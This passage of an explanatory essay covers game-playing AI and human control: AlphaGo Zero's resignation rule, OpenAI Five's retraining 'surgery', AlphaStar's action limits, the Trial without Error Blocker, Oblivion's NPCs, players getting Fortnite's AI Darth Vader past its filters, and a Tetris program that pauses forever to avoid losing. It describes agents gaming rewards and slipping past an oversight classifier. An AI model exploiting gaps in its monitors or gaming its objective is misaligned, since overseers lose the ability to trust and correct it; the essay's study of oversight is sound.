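The first term penalises wrong value estimates. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term pulls the move probabilities p towards π, the proportions in which the search explored the moves. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers θ from growing too large. Better estimates lead to better searches, which provide better training data.

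AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, or about 19 a second. The researchers launched this training run and could end it, while an ordinary program started each game.

AlphaZero used almost the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver and colleagues (2018) describe training a separate network for each game. The method is therefore more general than any player it produces, since the network that plays chess cannot play Go.

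### When the program resigns

Go players normally resign a hopeless game, and DeepMind's programs do too. The original AlphaGo resigned when its best available move had a value below −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to a winning chance below 10 per cent. In the fourth game against Lee, its screen displayed a message that AlphaGo resigned.

During self-play, AlphaGo Zero saves computing time by resigning when the values of the current position and the best next move are both below a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the program spends time on lost games, and if it is too high, the program resigns games it could have won. Silver and colleagues set the threshold automatically to keep these false resignations below 5 per cent. To measure them, the program turns resignation off in 10 per cent of games and plays these to the end.

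In this invented example, a program has played 25,000 games, 2,500 of them with resignation switched off. With a threshold of −0.8, a player would have resigned in 2,200 of those 2,500 games. The same player went on to win 154 of them, so the rate of false resignations is 154 / 2,200 = 7 per cent, which is too high. With a threshold of −0.9, a player would have resigned in 2,000 games and won 60 of them, a rate of 3 per cent, so the program can use this threshold. A value of −0.9 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of winning.

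The test games also protect the training data. A resigned game counts as a loss, so every false resignation trains the network to treat a winnable position as lost. The network would then rate similar positions lower and could resign in them again. If no games continued past that point, nothing in the data would correct the mistake. The tic-tac-toe program that learned from interruptions scored as losses had a similar problem, but in that case the operator ended the games.

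Resigning is the closest these programs come to stopping themselves, but it ends only the current game. In self-play, the process keeps running and starts another. The AlphaGo Zero network has outputs for moves but none for resigning. Instead, a fixed rule in the surrounding program compares two numbers with a threshold and ends the game if both are below it.

Chess protocols differ on whether an engine can resign. An XBoard engine can send the command "resign". UCI has no such command, so an engine in a hopeless position keeps proposing moves as long as the GUI sends "go". Tournament software often ends such games based on the scores the engines report.

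### What the programs can affect

AlphaGo Zero receives the current positions of both players' stones, their positions on the preceding seven turns, and the colour to play. This input consists of 17 grids of 19 by 19 points, or 6,137 numbers. The network has 362 outputs for choosing a move, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs for moves, and the program removes the illegal ones. Both programs can only make a legal move or resign. Neither the inputs nor the outputs include the operator, the computer or the command that ends the process. As with the tic-tac-toe program, no move can make such a program harder to switch off.

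The search in a chess engine has the same limits, but the engine as a whole is ordinary software. It can open files, use memory and ignore certain signals, such as SIGTERM. A malicious programmer could write an engine that restarted itself whenever somebody closed it, but that behaviour would come from the programmer's code, not from the search for checkmate. When engines discussed on TalkChess failed to stop, the causes were bugs, such as missing code and bad timing between threads, that a better search would not have made more likely.

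All of these programs choose their own moves, but playing better does not enable them to start without a command. A UCI engine needs a command for each search, an XBoard engine needs one for each game, and AlphaGo Zero needed one for a training run of millions of games. The longer a command lasts, the fewer chances a person has to reconsider it, but they can still cancel it at any time.

None of the programs sets its own goal, and in some cases the user can reverse it. XBoard can set an engine to play "giveaway" chess, the same reversal that Samuel described for checkers.

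AlphaGo Zero does not learn from being stopped, because it labels a game's positions with the result only once there is one. If an engineer ends the process halfway through a game, its positions get no label. Stockfish keeps positions, scores and statistics about moves from one search to the next, but it does not record who ended a search or why.

The XBoard protocol leaves more room for such learning. After each game the GUI sends the result, and Mann and Muller suggest that engines can use this message to trigger learning. An asterisk as the result means the game was unfinished. If a programmer carelessly counted it as a loss, the engine could learn to avoid interruptions as the tic-tac-toe learner did, perhaps by playing shorter or livelier games. Mann and Muller add that the message may not arrive when the user resets the board or exits, in which case the engine would learn nothing from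 being stopped.

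## OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and other agents that play in real time

A real-time video game keeps changing while a player thinks, unlike a chess position, which stays the same until someone moves. A program that plays such a game may have to act several times a second, and nobody can examine each action before it takes effect. Wiener worried about a similar situation, in which a machine works faster than the person in charge of it.

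In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II.

### How OpenAI Five plays

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five controlled a whole team with five copies of one neural network. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the program acted on every fourth frame, so each hero took 7.5 actions a second. That is about 20,000 actions in a game, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves.

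At each step, the network received about 16,000 values describing what a human player could see, such as the position and health of each unit. It then chose an action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and usually a target. In the games against the world champions, a hero had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 actions available, depending on the hero. This action set is much larger than a chess program's, but it too contains only things a player can do inside the game. Hand-written rules determined some choices, including which items to buy.

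OpenAI Five reacted about as fast as a person. The network received frames in groups of four, and the game ran for another four frames while the network calculated. A surprising event could therefore affect its actions only after five to eight frames (167 to 267 milliseconds). Berner and colleagues compare this with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, and they think that people probably react more slowly during a Dota game.

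A program with human-like reaction times is still hard to supervise, because a supervisor would have to see each proposed action, judge it and respond before the game carried it out. A person needs 250 milliseconds just to notice something, and each hero acts about twice in that time.

The time pressure on OpenAI Five, however, came from playing against people, because OpenAI's version of the game could be paused. At every step, the game engine sent its current state to a helper program and paused until an action came back. If an engineer had disconnected the network, the game would presumably have frozen. Training games also ran at about half the normal speed, because OpenAI could then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

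OpenAI Five had no equivalent of AlphaGo's rule for resigning. In a public online event in April 2019, it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the human team abandoned, and never abandoned a game itself.

### Stopping the training run to change the program

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days between 30 June 2018 and 22 April 2019. The process took ten months because the engineers often restarted the run or went back to an earlier version. The system used up to 172,800 processors to run games in which the program played against current and past versions of itself. A central store held the network's latest parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the information needed to stop and restart training.

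The engineers had several reasons to interrupt the run. Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, kept changing the game, and OpenAI wanted to give the network more information and more kinds of action. A new network would have needed months to catch up after each change, so the team developed a procedure they called surgery. They converted the existing network offline into one with a different structure that played the same way, then resumed training. They did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks, and also made many unsuccessful attempts.

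A small example shows how a network can gain an input without losing any skill. Suppose one part of the network calculates

y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂

When x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, y is 0.8. The engineers now want to add a third input, x₃, for the time until new units appear on the map. If they gave it a random weight, it would disturb everything the network had learned. They instead give it a weight of zero:

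y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0x₃

The result is still 0.8, whatever the value of x₃. As training continues, it moves the new weight away from zero if the information turns out to be useful. Berner and colleagues state the general requirement as

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s

Here E is the code that turns the game state into inputs for the network, π is the policy, and the hats mark the new versions. The new program must choose its actions exactly as the old one did in every situation, even though it receives more information. For some changes, the engineers could only approximate this.

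OpenAI Five's engineers introduced new actions gradually. Dota players can pay to revive a dead hero immediately, which is called buyback, and a hand-written rule originally made this decision. When the engineers handed the decision to the network all at once, it used buyback badly, then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. The engineers instead started by allowing a new action in none of the training games and slowly increased the share to all of them. If the program's skill fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

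The engineers also corrected unwanted habits by changing the reward. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one part of the map, which brought quick rewards but lost resources elsewhere. The engineers then assigned heroes to areas at random and deducted 0.15 points for each second a hero spent in the wrong one, compared with the 5 points awarded for a win. Later tests suggested that this penalty may have been unnecessary.

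OpenAI Five's operators could decide what the program perceived, what it could do and what it was rewarded for, and none of this depended on how the program behaved. They edited the network's parameters offline, as data, and could restore an old copy if they disliked the result. None of the policy's available actions could access the stored parameters. OpenAI switched the program off for good on 22 April 2019, nine days after it had beaten the world champions and one day after the public event ended.

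The team had this control without fully understanding the network. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member discovered that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues do not know why zero was special. Their methods also made it hard to remove parts of the network, so they left some obsolete inputs in place with a constant value. When they trained a new network from scratch with the final design, it took two months and won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The repeated changes had saved time but apparently left OpenAI Five weaker than it could have been.

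### AlphaStar's limits on speed and sight

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, puts up buildings and commands an army that may contain hundreds of units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate moves from 971,000 recorded human games, then played against other agents for 44 days and learned from the results.

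A StarCraft program can gain a large advantage from speed alone. According to Scientific American, some earlier programs carried out tens of thousands of actions a minute, while professionals make more than 300. DeepMind therefore worked out limits for AlphaStar with professional players and Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher. A monitoring layer between AlphaStar and the game allowed at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. By the game's own count, which works differently, the final version averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on which of the three factions it played. The human averages were 234 to 317.

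AlphaStar also had to use a camera. Like a human player, it saw only part of the map in detail, and it moved this view with a special action. Outside the view, it received little information about enemy units beyond their position. Blizzard Entertainment's notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, overstated the restriction by saying that AlphaStar could move units only to places within its view. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it could select its own units anywhere and send them to places outside the view, in some respects more precisely than a person could, but it made little use of these abilities in practice.

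Two delays slowed AlphaStar's reactions. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The network also set the wait before its next observation, which averaged 370 milliseconds but sometimes lasted several seconds. It could not respond to anything new during that wait.

The monitoring layer limited AlphaStar's rate of actions without needing a person to watch it, and AlphaStar could not bypass it. But the layer was designed for fair play and limited only the number of actions, so 22 disastrous ones would have passed. An operator worried about harm would need a filter that could distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

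No person could have followed AlphaStar's training game by game. DeepMind trained 12 agents at once, each in 16,000 simultaneous matches, for a total of 192,000. DeepMind (2019) described the training as fully automated. One program assigned the matches and reset some agents to an earlier state. For example, some agents had the task of finding weaknesses in the three main agents. The program reset such an agent once it had beaten all three in more than 70 per cent of games, or after a fixed amount of training. The rewards depended on match results and on how closely an agent followed human strategies, so they gave no agent a reason to avoid a reset.

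The matches ran on "preemptible" machines, which a cloud provider can take back at short notice, so it was probably routine for games to be stopped partway through.

### The anonymous matches

In 2019, DeepMind tested AlphaStar against the public on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. Players in Europe could opt in through a pop-up window and change their choice at any time. DeepMind decided when its agents played, and the usual matchmaking system chose the opponents and maps. AlphaStar used an anonymous account so that opponents would play normally. Players who had opted in therefore did not know which of their games were against AlphaStar, but a loss still lowered their rating as usual.

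The researchers tested three versions. The first had only imitated human games, the second had also spent 27 days playing against other agents, and the third had completed all 44 days of that training. They halted the second version's trial while its rating was still rising, because its anonymity had been compromised after 50 games. For the third version, they used several accounts, partly to avoid identification.

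People decided when the AlphaStar trials began and ended, but neither Vinyals and colleagues nor Blizzard Entertainment describes anyone approving its actions during a match. AlphaStar had no action that could prolong a trial, and it could not learn from being halted because DeepMind did not use these matches for training.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The developers of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not try to approve each action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had tested a similar kind of oversight on three older, simpler Atari games. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe if a person was always ready to block its actions.

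Reinforcement learning alone cannot guarantee that an agent never takes a harmful action, because the agent has to try such an action, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. Nothing that happens in an Atari game does real damage, so the researchers had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic for the experiment. They chose outcomes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game.

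| Game | Outcome declared catastrophic | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Each experiment had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
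2. The researchers paused the game and used the recorded decisions to train a classifier, the Blocker, which predicts whether a person would block an action.
3. The Blocker replaced the overseer, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks those above a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that aimed to block every catastrophic action, even if it also blocked some harmless ones. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

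For comparison, the researchers trained agents that they penalized for catastrophes but did not block from causing them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, the catastrophes continued even though the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by playing on. The cause seems to have been forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it rarely received the penalty, so further training could overwrite what it had learned.

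To test this explanation, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophic action while the Blocker was in place. During normal training, it made about 12 attempts per 1,000 games. The rate fell to about 3 when they switched learning off, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its top-rated action. With learning on, the probability the agent assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An operator who corrects such an agent only through rewards cannot assume the correction will last, but could leave the Blocker in place permanently.

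The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on. One of them had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, but the Blocker stopped every attempt.

### How the agent got past the Blocker in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that flees from a coyote. Learning agents are known to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more points than they would on the harder Level 2. The agent could therefore gain points by dying, which the Blocker was supposed to prevent.

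An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very low at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had begun to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it. This position looked different from the examples in the Blocker's training data, and the Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger.

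The agent could get past the Blocker without knowing it existed. It tried many actions, some got through, and those that led to a higher score became more frequent. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for the classifier's mistakes. A filter that works on an agent's early behaviour may therefore fail later, because training keeps changing that behaviour and rewards the agent for using any gap that raises its score.

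The researchers then checked the Blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling errors, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. The death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is 50 times lower than without oversight.

### What human oversight costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching with the formula

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic and the Blocker needed 120 examples. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

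The human time required rises steeply as the agent becomes safer. After the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 catastrophic examples would then take about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder Atari game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year. They concluded that their method would not scale as it stood and suggested, among other things, calling on the overseer only when the agent reached an unfamiliar or dangerous situation.

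Later work has let machines make more of the decisions about when to intervene. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and passes control to a safer policy based on human demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on learning in the physical world, reviews several more recent methods. Most still rely on a person to watch the agent, decide when to step in and supply the correction. One of them, RLIF, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which people step in. This is useful if people intervene only when something is going wrong, but it would be a poor way to train an agent that must also accept being switched off. In the method *UniIntervene++* proposes, a second learning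 agent, trained alongside the first, decides when to intervene and what correction to make. A person can still take over as a last resort.

### Correcting an action and halting the agent

Checking one OpenAI Five hero's 20,000 actions would take a person about four and a half hours at the 0.8 seconds per judgement measured in Pong. Checking all five heroes would take about 22 hours, for a game that lasts 45 minutes. Saunders and colleagues say that human blocking cannot work for inherently fast tasks. Slowing the task down is possible in a simulation, but it may make learning too slow, and it isn't an option in a match against people.

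Halting the program takes one decision instead of 100,000. If the operator takes a full second to react, each hero acts another seven or eight times, but those actions affect only a game that is about to end. The agents' speed therefore made them hard to correct action by action, but not hard to halt. A one-second delay would matter more in a self-driving car.

OpenAI used automated tests to help its engineers notice when a change had made OpenAI Five worse. Separate computers played the latest version against older agents of known strength and produced a new skill rating about every two hours. But such a rating only detects a loss of skill. In Road Runner, for example, the agent's deaths increased its score, so anyone monitoring only the score would have mistaken the failure for progress.

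## Computer-controlled characters in commercial games

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar took the place of human players and played to win. In the games industry, "game AI" usually means non-player characters (NPCs), such as the guards, shopkeepers and enemies in a game's world. Designers write most of what NPCs do in advance, even though the characters often seem to act on their own initiative, and they want an entertaining character more than a strong opponent. Parvini (2024) reported in *Video game studios are powering up NPCs with AI* that games relied for decades on scripted and rather stilted exchanges between these characters and the player.

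### One guard built in three ways

A guard patrolling a warehouse in a game might come to a dark storeroom, walk to the switch and turn on the light without the player doing anything. A programmer can produce this behaviour in at least three ways.

A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A guard, for example, starts in the state "patrol", in which he walks along his route. If the next room is dark, one rule moves him to the state "light", in which he goes to the switch and presses it. Another rule returns him to "patrol" once the room is lit. The game checks these rules many times a second.

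State machines become hard to manage as they grow. A machine with three states can have up to six transitions between them, and one with 20 states can have up to 380. Grand Text Auto (2008) observed that any change to a very large machine could produce unexpected results.

A behaviour tree arranges the same decisions as branches in order of priority. For this guard, the branches might be:

1. If an intruder is visible, attack.
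2. If the next room is dark, walk to the switch and press it.
3. Otherwise, continue the patrol.

At each update, the game starts at the top and takes the first branch that applies. A programmer can add the light-switch behaviour by inserting one branch, without revising every other state.

A planner works out the sequence of a character's actions while the game is running. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) describes the planner he built for F.E.A.R., a shooting game Monolith Productions released in 2005. The programmer gives each character goals and actions, and specifies each action's requirements, effects and numerical weight. The planner then searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total weight.

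The light switch comes from Orkin's experience. Late in developing an earlier game, No One Lives Forever 2, his team decided that characters should turn on the lights in dark rooms, and had to revise a separate state machine inside every goal. He wrote that in F.E.A.R. they could have added one action and one new requirement for walking. The table adapts his example, but the costs and the lantern are invented.

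| Action | Requires | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk into the storeroom | The room is lit | The guard is in the storeroom | 1 |
| Press the switch | The switch works | The room is lit | 2 |
| Fetch a lantern | Nothing | The room is lit | 5 |

If the guard's goal is to be in the storeroom, the plan with the lowest cost, 3, is to press the switch and walk in. If the player has broken the switch, the guard presses it and nothing happens. The game records the failure, and the planner then finds the plan with the lantern, at a cost of 6, without needing a rule that a guard with a broken switch should fetch a lantern.

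Orkin describes a soldier in F.E.A.R. who solves a similar problem. The player holds a door shut, so the soldier fails to open it and tries to kick it in. When that fails too, he dives through a window and attacks at close range.

The planner finds new ways to reach its goals, but people still set those goals. When Orkin's team placed a soldier with no goals in a level, he did nothing, even when he could see the player. They then gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier fired his gun and the assassin lunged from a wall. The rat had no action for attacking, so it kept patrolling.

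In *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games*, Orkin (2003) wrote that such characters decide "autonomously" which goal to pursue. They use priorities to choose among the goals their designers have given them, and cannot add new ones. The guard with the light switch starts an activity without a fresh command, but he is following a programmer's standing instruction, like the scheduled payroll program.

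### Soldiers that protect themselves

Orkin wanted the soldiers in F.E.A.R. to "value their lives", so he gave them goals for dodging and taking cover. A soldier therefore moves when the player aims at him. The soldier may also disobey an order from the part of the program that coordinates his squad, because fleeing from a grenade can have a higher priority than advancing.

This self-preservation applies only to dangers inside the game. The planner represents the world as a short list of facts, and Orkin's examples include whether the target is dead, whether the weapon is loaded and where the character is. None of them concerns the pause menu or the process running the game. A soldier acts only when the game updates him, so he does nothing after the player quits.

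In No One Lives Forever 2, if the player shot a character who was working at a desk, he would finish his work, stand up, push in his chair and only then fall dead. Dying had a higher priority than working (100 versus 8), but each goal had to end cleanly before another could begin. The delay resembles a cooperative stop that takes effect late, and it came from the way the programmers had separated the goals. In F.E.A.R., the goals shared information about what the character was doing, so a character shot at his desk could slump over it.

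Players also saw intentions that the program did not contain. Soldiers in F.E.A.R. appeared to coordinate attacks from two sides, when each was only moving to the nearest cover. The last survivor of a squad called for reinforcements, although Orkin's team had given him no way to summon any. The player soon met more enemies anyway and assumed they had answered the call. One player was impressed that the soldiers obeyed each other's spoken orders, but the game selected their actions before their lines, so the dialogue was poor evidence of how they made decisions.

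### Radiant AI in Oblivion

In Bethesda's role-playing game The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion (2006), the Radiant AI system assigned townspeople general goals, such as getting food, and let them work out how to meet those goals. Before the release, fans asked Bethesda whether characters would really act independently of scripts. According to UESPWiki's *Oblivion Fan Interview*, Bethesda replied that the system could do such things, but added, "I'm not saying they are in there".

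The best-supported story of unforeseen behaviour involves a merchant who sells skooma, a drug in the game. The player was supposed to meet him during a quest, but in testing he was sometimes already dead. Characters from a nearby skooma den had run out of the drug and killed him for his supply. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes this account from a developer. The Escapist's *Oblivion NPCs Brought Their World to Life* identifies the developer as Emil Pagliarulo, a designer on the game.

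Bethesda's developers had supplied everything the killers needed, including the craving, the merchant's stock and the ability to kill, but had not foreseen how these would combine. Like the guard who fetches a lantern, the characters found a new way to reach a goal that somebody else had set, but this time the result broke a quest.

Lead programmer Guy Carver described a milder case, which GameBanshee's *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Team Q&A #5* reproduces. Three companions were helping him clear out goblins, and two ran ahead and died. When he returned to the city, characters in a bar were discussing the failed mission, which annoyed him because he thought the two were to blame for their own deaths.

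Other stories have weaker support. The Escapist retells one about a quarrel over a rake and another about a hungry guard. Fans have repeated both for years, usually without naming a developer who saw them happen, so they are better treated as legend.

Bethesda reduced this freedom before release. Pagliarulo said designers need some control over their scenarios and that "things can go haywire when NPCs have a mind of their own", but this doesn't explain how Bethesda made the change. The GamesBeat writer, who had played the finished game for more than 200 hours, could readily recall only one unusual incident, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. GameBanshee's *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Retrospective* reports a later comment by Pete Hines of Bethesda that the team was "only scratching the surface" of what it could do, along with criticism of the characters' largely static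 routines.

Some odd behaviour remained. PC Gamer's *After hearing the king of funny Elder Scrolls clips explain how Oblivion* describes Shameer, a character who habitually steals food. Bacon_, who makes popular videos of such incidents, told the magazine that they happen when one system reacts to another, and that viewers can usually work out exactly why a character did something. Samuel had made a similar claim about his checkers program.

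Bethesda stayed cautious when it developed the system for Skyrim, the next game in the series. According to FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an enormous investment*, designer Bruce Nesmith recalled that the game's director, Todd Howard, responded to early plans by asking for ideas that did not involve murder.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Bethesda could test its characters for years before selling the game, but Epic Games had to correct one of its own in public on 16 May 2025, when it added a talking Darth Vader, the Star Wars villain, to its online game Fortnite. A team of players could recruit him and take turns speaking to him by pressing a button (Epic Games, *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered*, 2025). Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and a model from ElevenLabs converted them to speech in the voice of the late actor James Earl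 Jones, with his family's approval.

Players got the AI-powered Darth Vader in Fortnite to swear almost immediately. When the streamer Loserfruit asked him a question full of swear words, he repeated them while telling her that such vulgarity did not become her, according to Kotaku. More seriously, PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reported that players had got him to use homophobic slurs. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* more cautiously wrote that Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur in one clip. Epic replied that he had been responding to a prompt about carcinogens.

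Epic kept Vader in the game and changed him through hotfixes, which are small corrections to a game already in use. At 11:19 a.m. Eastern time on launch day, Epic announced a fix for the swearing, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. Epic said it had made the change within 30 minutes of the incident, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. Epic also said it had fixed the response about carcinogens.

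Epic had given Vader written instructions and placed filters around the language model before the launch, but it did not say which of these the hotfixes changed. In F.E.A.R., a programmer could find and delete a line of dialogue that caused a problem. A language model generates each reply, so a developer has no single line to delete and must block a range of possible replies or make them less likely. On launch day, players kept looking for remarks that would get past Epic's restrictions.

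Their search resembles the Road Runner agent's discovery of gaps in the Blocker, but here people did the searching, and Vader gained nothing by swearing.

Epic could also end the conversation as a penalty for misuse. A representative told Game File that if a player repeatedly tried to make Vader break his instructions, he would leave the squad, and the player could not recruit him again during that session. In the story, this looks like a villain losing patience.

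Peters's *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite* quotes Saxs Persson, an Epic executive, on the company's general approach: "We do our best job on day one." Persson said it was more important that the company could fix problems quickly afterwards. This works only if somebody notices the problem and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. Vader's failures were unusually easy to find because thousands of players were testing him and publishing the results.

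### Characters that can change the game by talking

Epic later offered similar technology to people who build their own games inside Fortnite. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes characters that remember what happened during a session and can trigger events. The game's creator writes prompts that define how a character thinks, what it knows and how it behaves.

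Epic gives the example of a character guarding a tournament, whom the player must persuade that they are worthy to enter after reaching a certain level. The language model can return aval­ue in a fixed format, such as the status of a mission, along with its spoken reply, and the creator's code uses that value to open the city gates. Orkin hoped in 2006 that designers would one day treat speech as an action with conditions and effects, and in this system a conversation can change what happens next.

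The character can affect the game world only through events that the creator has connected to its output. A player may talk it into opening the gates too early, but it cannot open a door unless someone has written the code for that. Epic describes no way for the character to affect the servers it runs on.

A character's speech reaches a real person, whereas a chess engine's moves affect a person only in that the opponent may lose. Persson's team demonstrated this at an event in June 2025 with a character called Mr. Buttons, whose only purpose was to persuade the player to press a giant red button. A character that can take almost no actions may still persuade someone else to act. Epic's rules therefore restrict characters' roles as well as their actions. Creators may not build a character that gives medical or mental health guidance or acts as a romantic partner, and Epic can ban those who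 do.

According to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the company does not store players' audio or use it for training. It keeps a text log of a conversation only when a player reports the character, and it uses these logs to improve its safeguards. A character can therefore adapt during a session, but it is not trained on players walking away, so it does not learn from this to hold their attention. A studio that trained on conversations and rewarded longer ones could produce a character that tried to stop players from leaving.

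### Who can stop a character and who can change it

When a game runs on the player's own machine, the player can shut down its computer-controlled characters. Shutting down an online character that depends on a language model involves more people.

| Person or company | Soldier in F.E.A.R. or shopkeeper in Oblivion | Language-model character in Fortnite |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Quits the game, which ends the character | Stops talking or leaves, but the service continues for others |
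| Parent | Can stop the child playing the game | Can block conversations with AI characters on the child's account |
| Studio | Can publish a correction, but has no control over a copy running offline | Can change the character or withdraw it for everyone |
| Company hosting the language model | Not involved | Can stop supplying replies |

Parents control AI features across Epic's games through a permission in the child's account, according to Epic Games' *Parental Controls*. Epic kept conversation with Vader off for children until a parent allowed it.

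The company hosting the model may change. Epic said in April 2026 that Google's cloud service generated the replies. It later wrote in its documentation that it hosts the models itself, so it no longer depends on Google to keep the characters talking. Limited capacity is another reason for a host to intervene. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026), which announced that creators could publish games with these characters from 30 July 2026, said that Epic might later limit how much the characters could be used.

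Changing a character's behaviour is harder than shutting the character down. To stop Vader from swearing, Epic had to identify the problem, find a fix and hope that it also worked for different wording. Withdrawing him would have ended all his offensive replies, including kinds nobody had discovered yet, but would also have removed a popular attraction.

Someone playing an offline game such as Oblivion can quit at any moment, but when they restart it, the character Shameer will still steal food unless they install a modification that changes him. Epic's customers, by contrast, can receive a corrected character without doing anything.

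## The program that paused Tetris to avoid losing

A person playing Oblivion can pause or quit the game, but the characters inside it cannot. Computer scientist Tom Murphy's 2013 paper, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, described a program that pressed a game console's buttons in place of a human player, including the pause button. It played Tetris very badly. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. Murphy presented the paper at SIGBOVIK, a conference for comic research, with a note assuring the audience that the work was real.

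### How the software decided what counted as winning

Murphy worked with games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console with eight buttons on its controller and 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. He ran them in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator could save and restore the complete state of a game, so his software could try a series of button presses, check the result and go back.

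His first program, learnfun, analysed a short recording of Murphy playing. It looked for values in memory that went up, ignoring the picture and sound, and assumed that winning always means something increases, such as the score or the player's position in the level. Progress sometimes involves more than one value. In Super Mario Bros., level 2-1 comes after level 1-4, so the second number falls from 4 to 1 although the player has advanced. Learnfun therefore compared values in order, as a dictionary compares letters, checking the world first and the level only if the worlds were equal. It produced many such orderings from different parts of the recording and gave the most weight to those that rose most between the beginning and the end.

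The second program, playfun, searched for button presses that raised these values. It kept 40 possible continuations of the game, which Murphy called futures, each about one to 13 seconds long. It built them mostly from sixth-of-a-second snippets of his own recorded button presses. At every step, playfun tried about 40 snippets, followed each with all 40 futures, and chose the one whose futures raised the values most. Sixteen seconds of play took about an hour to compute.

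### Why playfun pressed pause

Tetris opens with several menus, which a player gets through by pressing Start. During the game, the same button pauses it. Murphy had pressed Start in his recording, so playfun's snippets included it. The button caused trouble from the beginning, as the program went in and out of the menu for several seconds before starting a game.

Playfun then stacked the pieces as quickly as it could, perhaps because the game awards a few points for each piece placed. It completed no lines, and Murphy judged its placement "worse than random". It looked at most 13 seconds ahead, so the danger of a full screen could not influence its choices until the end was close, when its play improved a little.

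Murphy doesn't explain the final pause in detail, but his remarks on another game, Bubble Bobble, suggest the reason. Some numbers in memory keep rising while a game is paused, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, so playfun probably scored a paused game as modest progress. As an invented example, suppose that placing the next piece ends the game in all 40 futures and raises none of the learned values. That option scores 0. If playfun pauses instead, ten futures include another press of Start, which resumes the game and loses it. In the other 30, the game stays paused and a rising counter adds 0.1 to each future's score, so pausing scores 3. Playfun always took the option with the highest score, so a difference like this would be enough to make it pause. It also regularly discarded its worst futures, which at this point would have been the ones that resumed the game.

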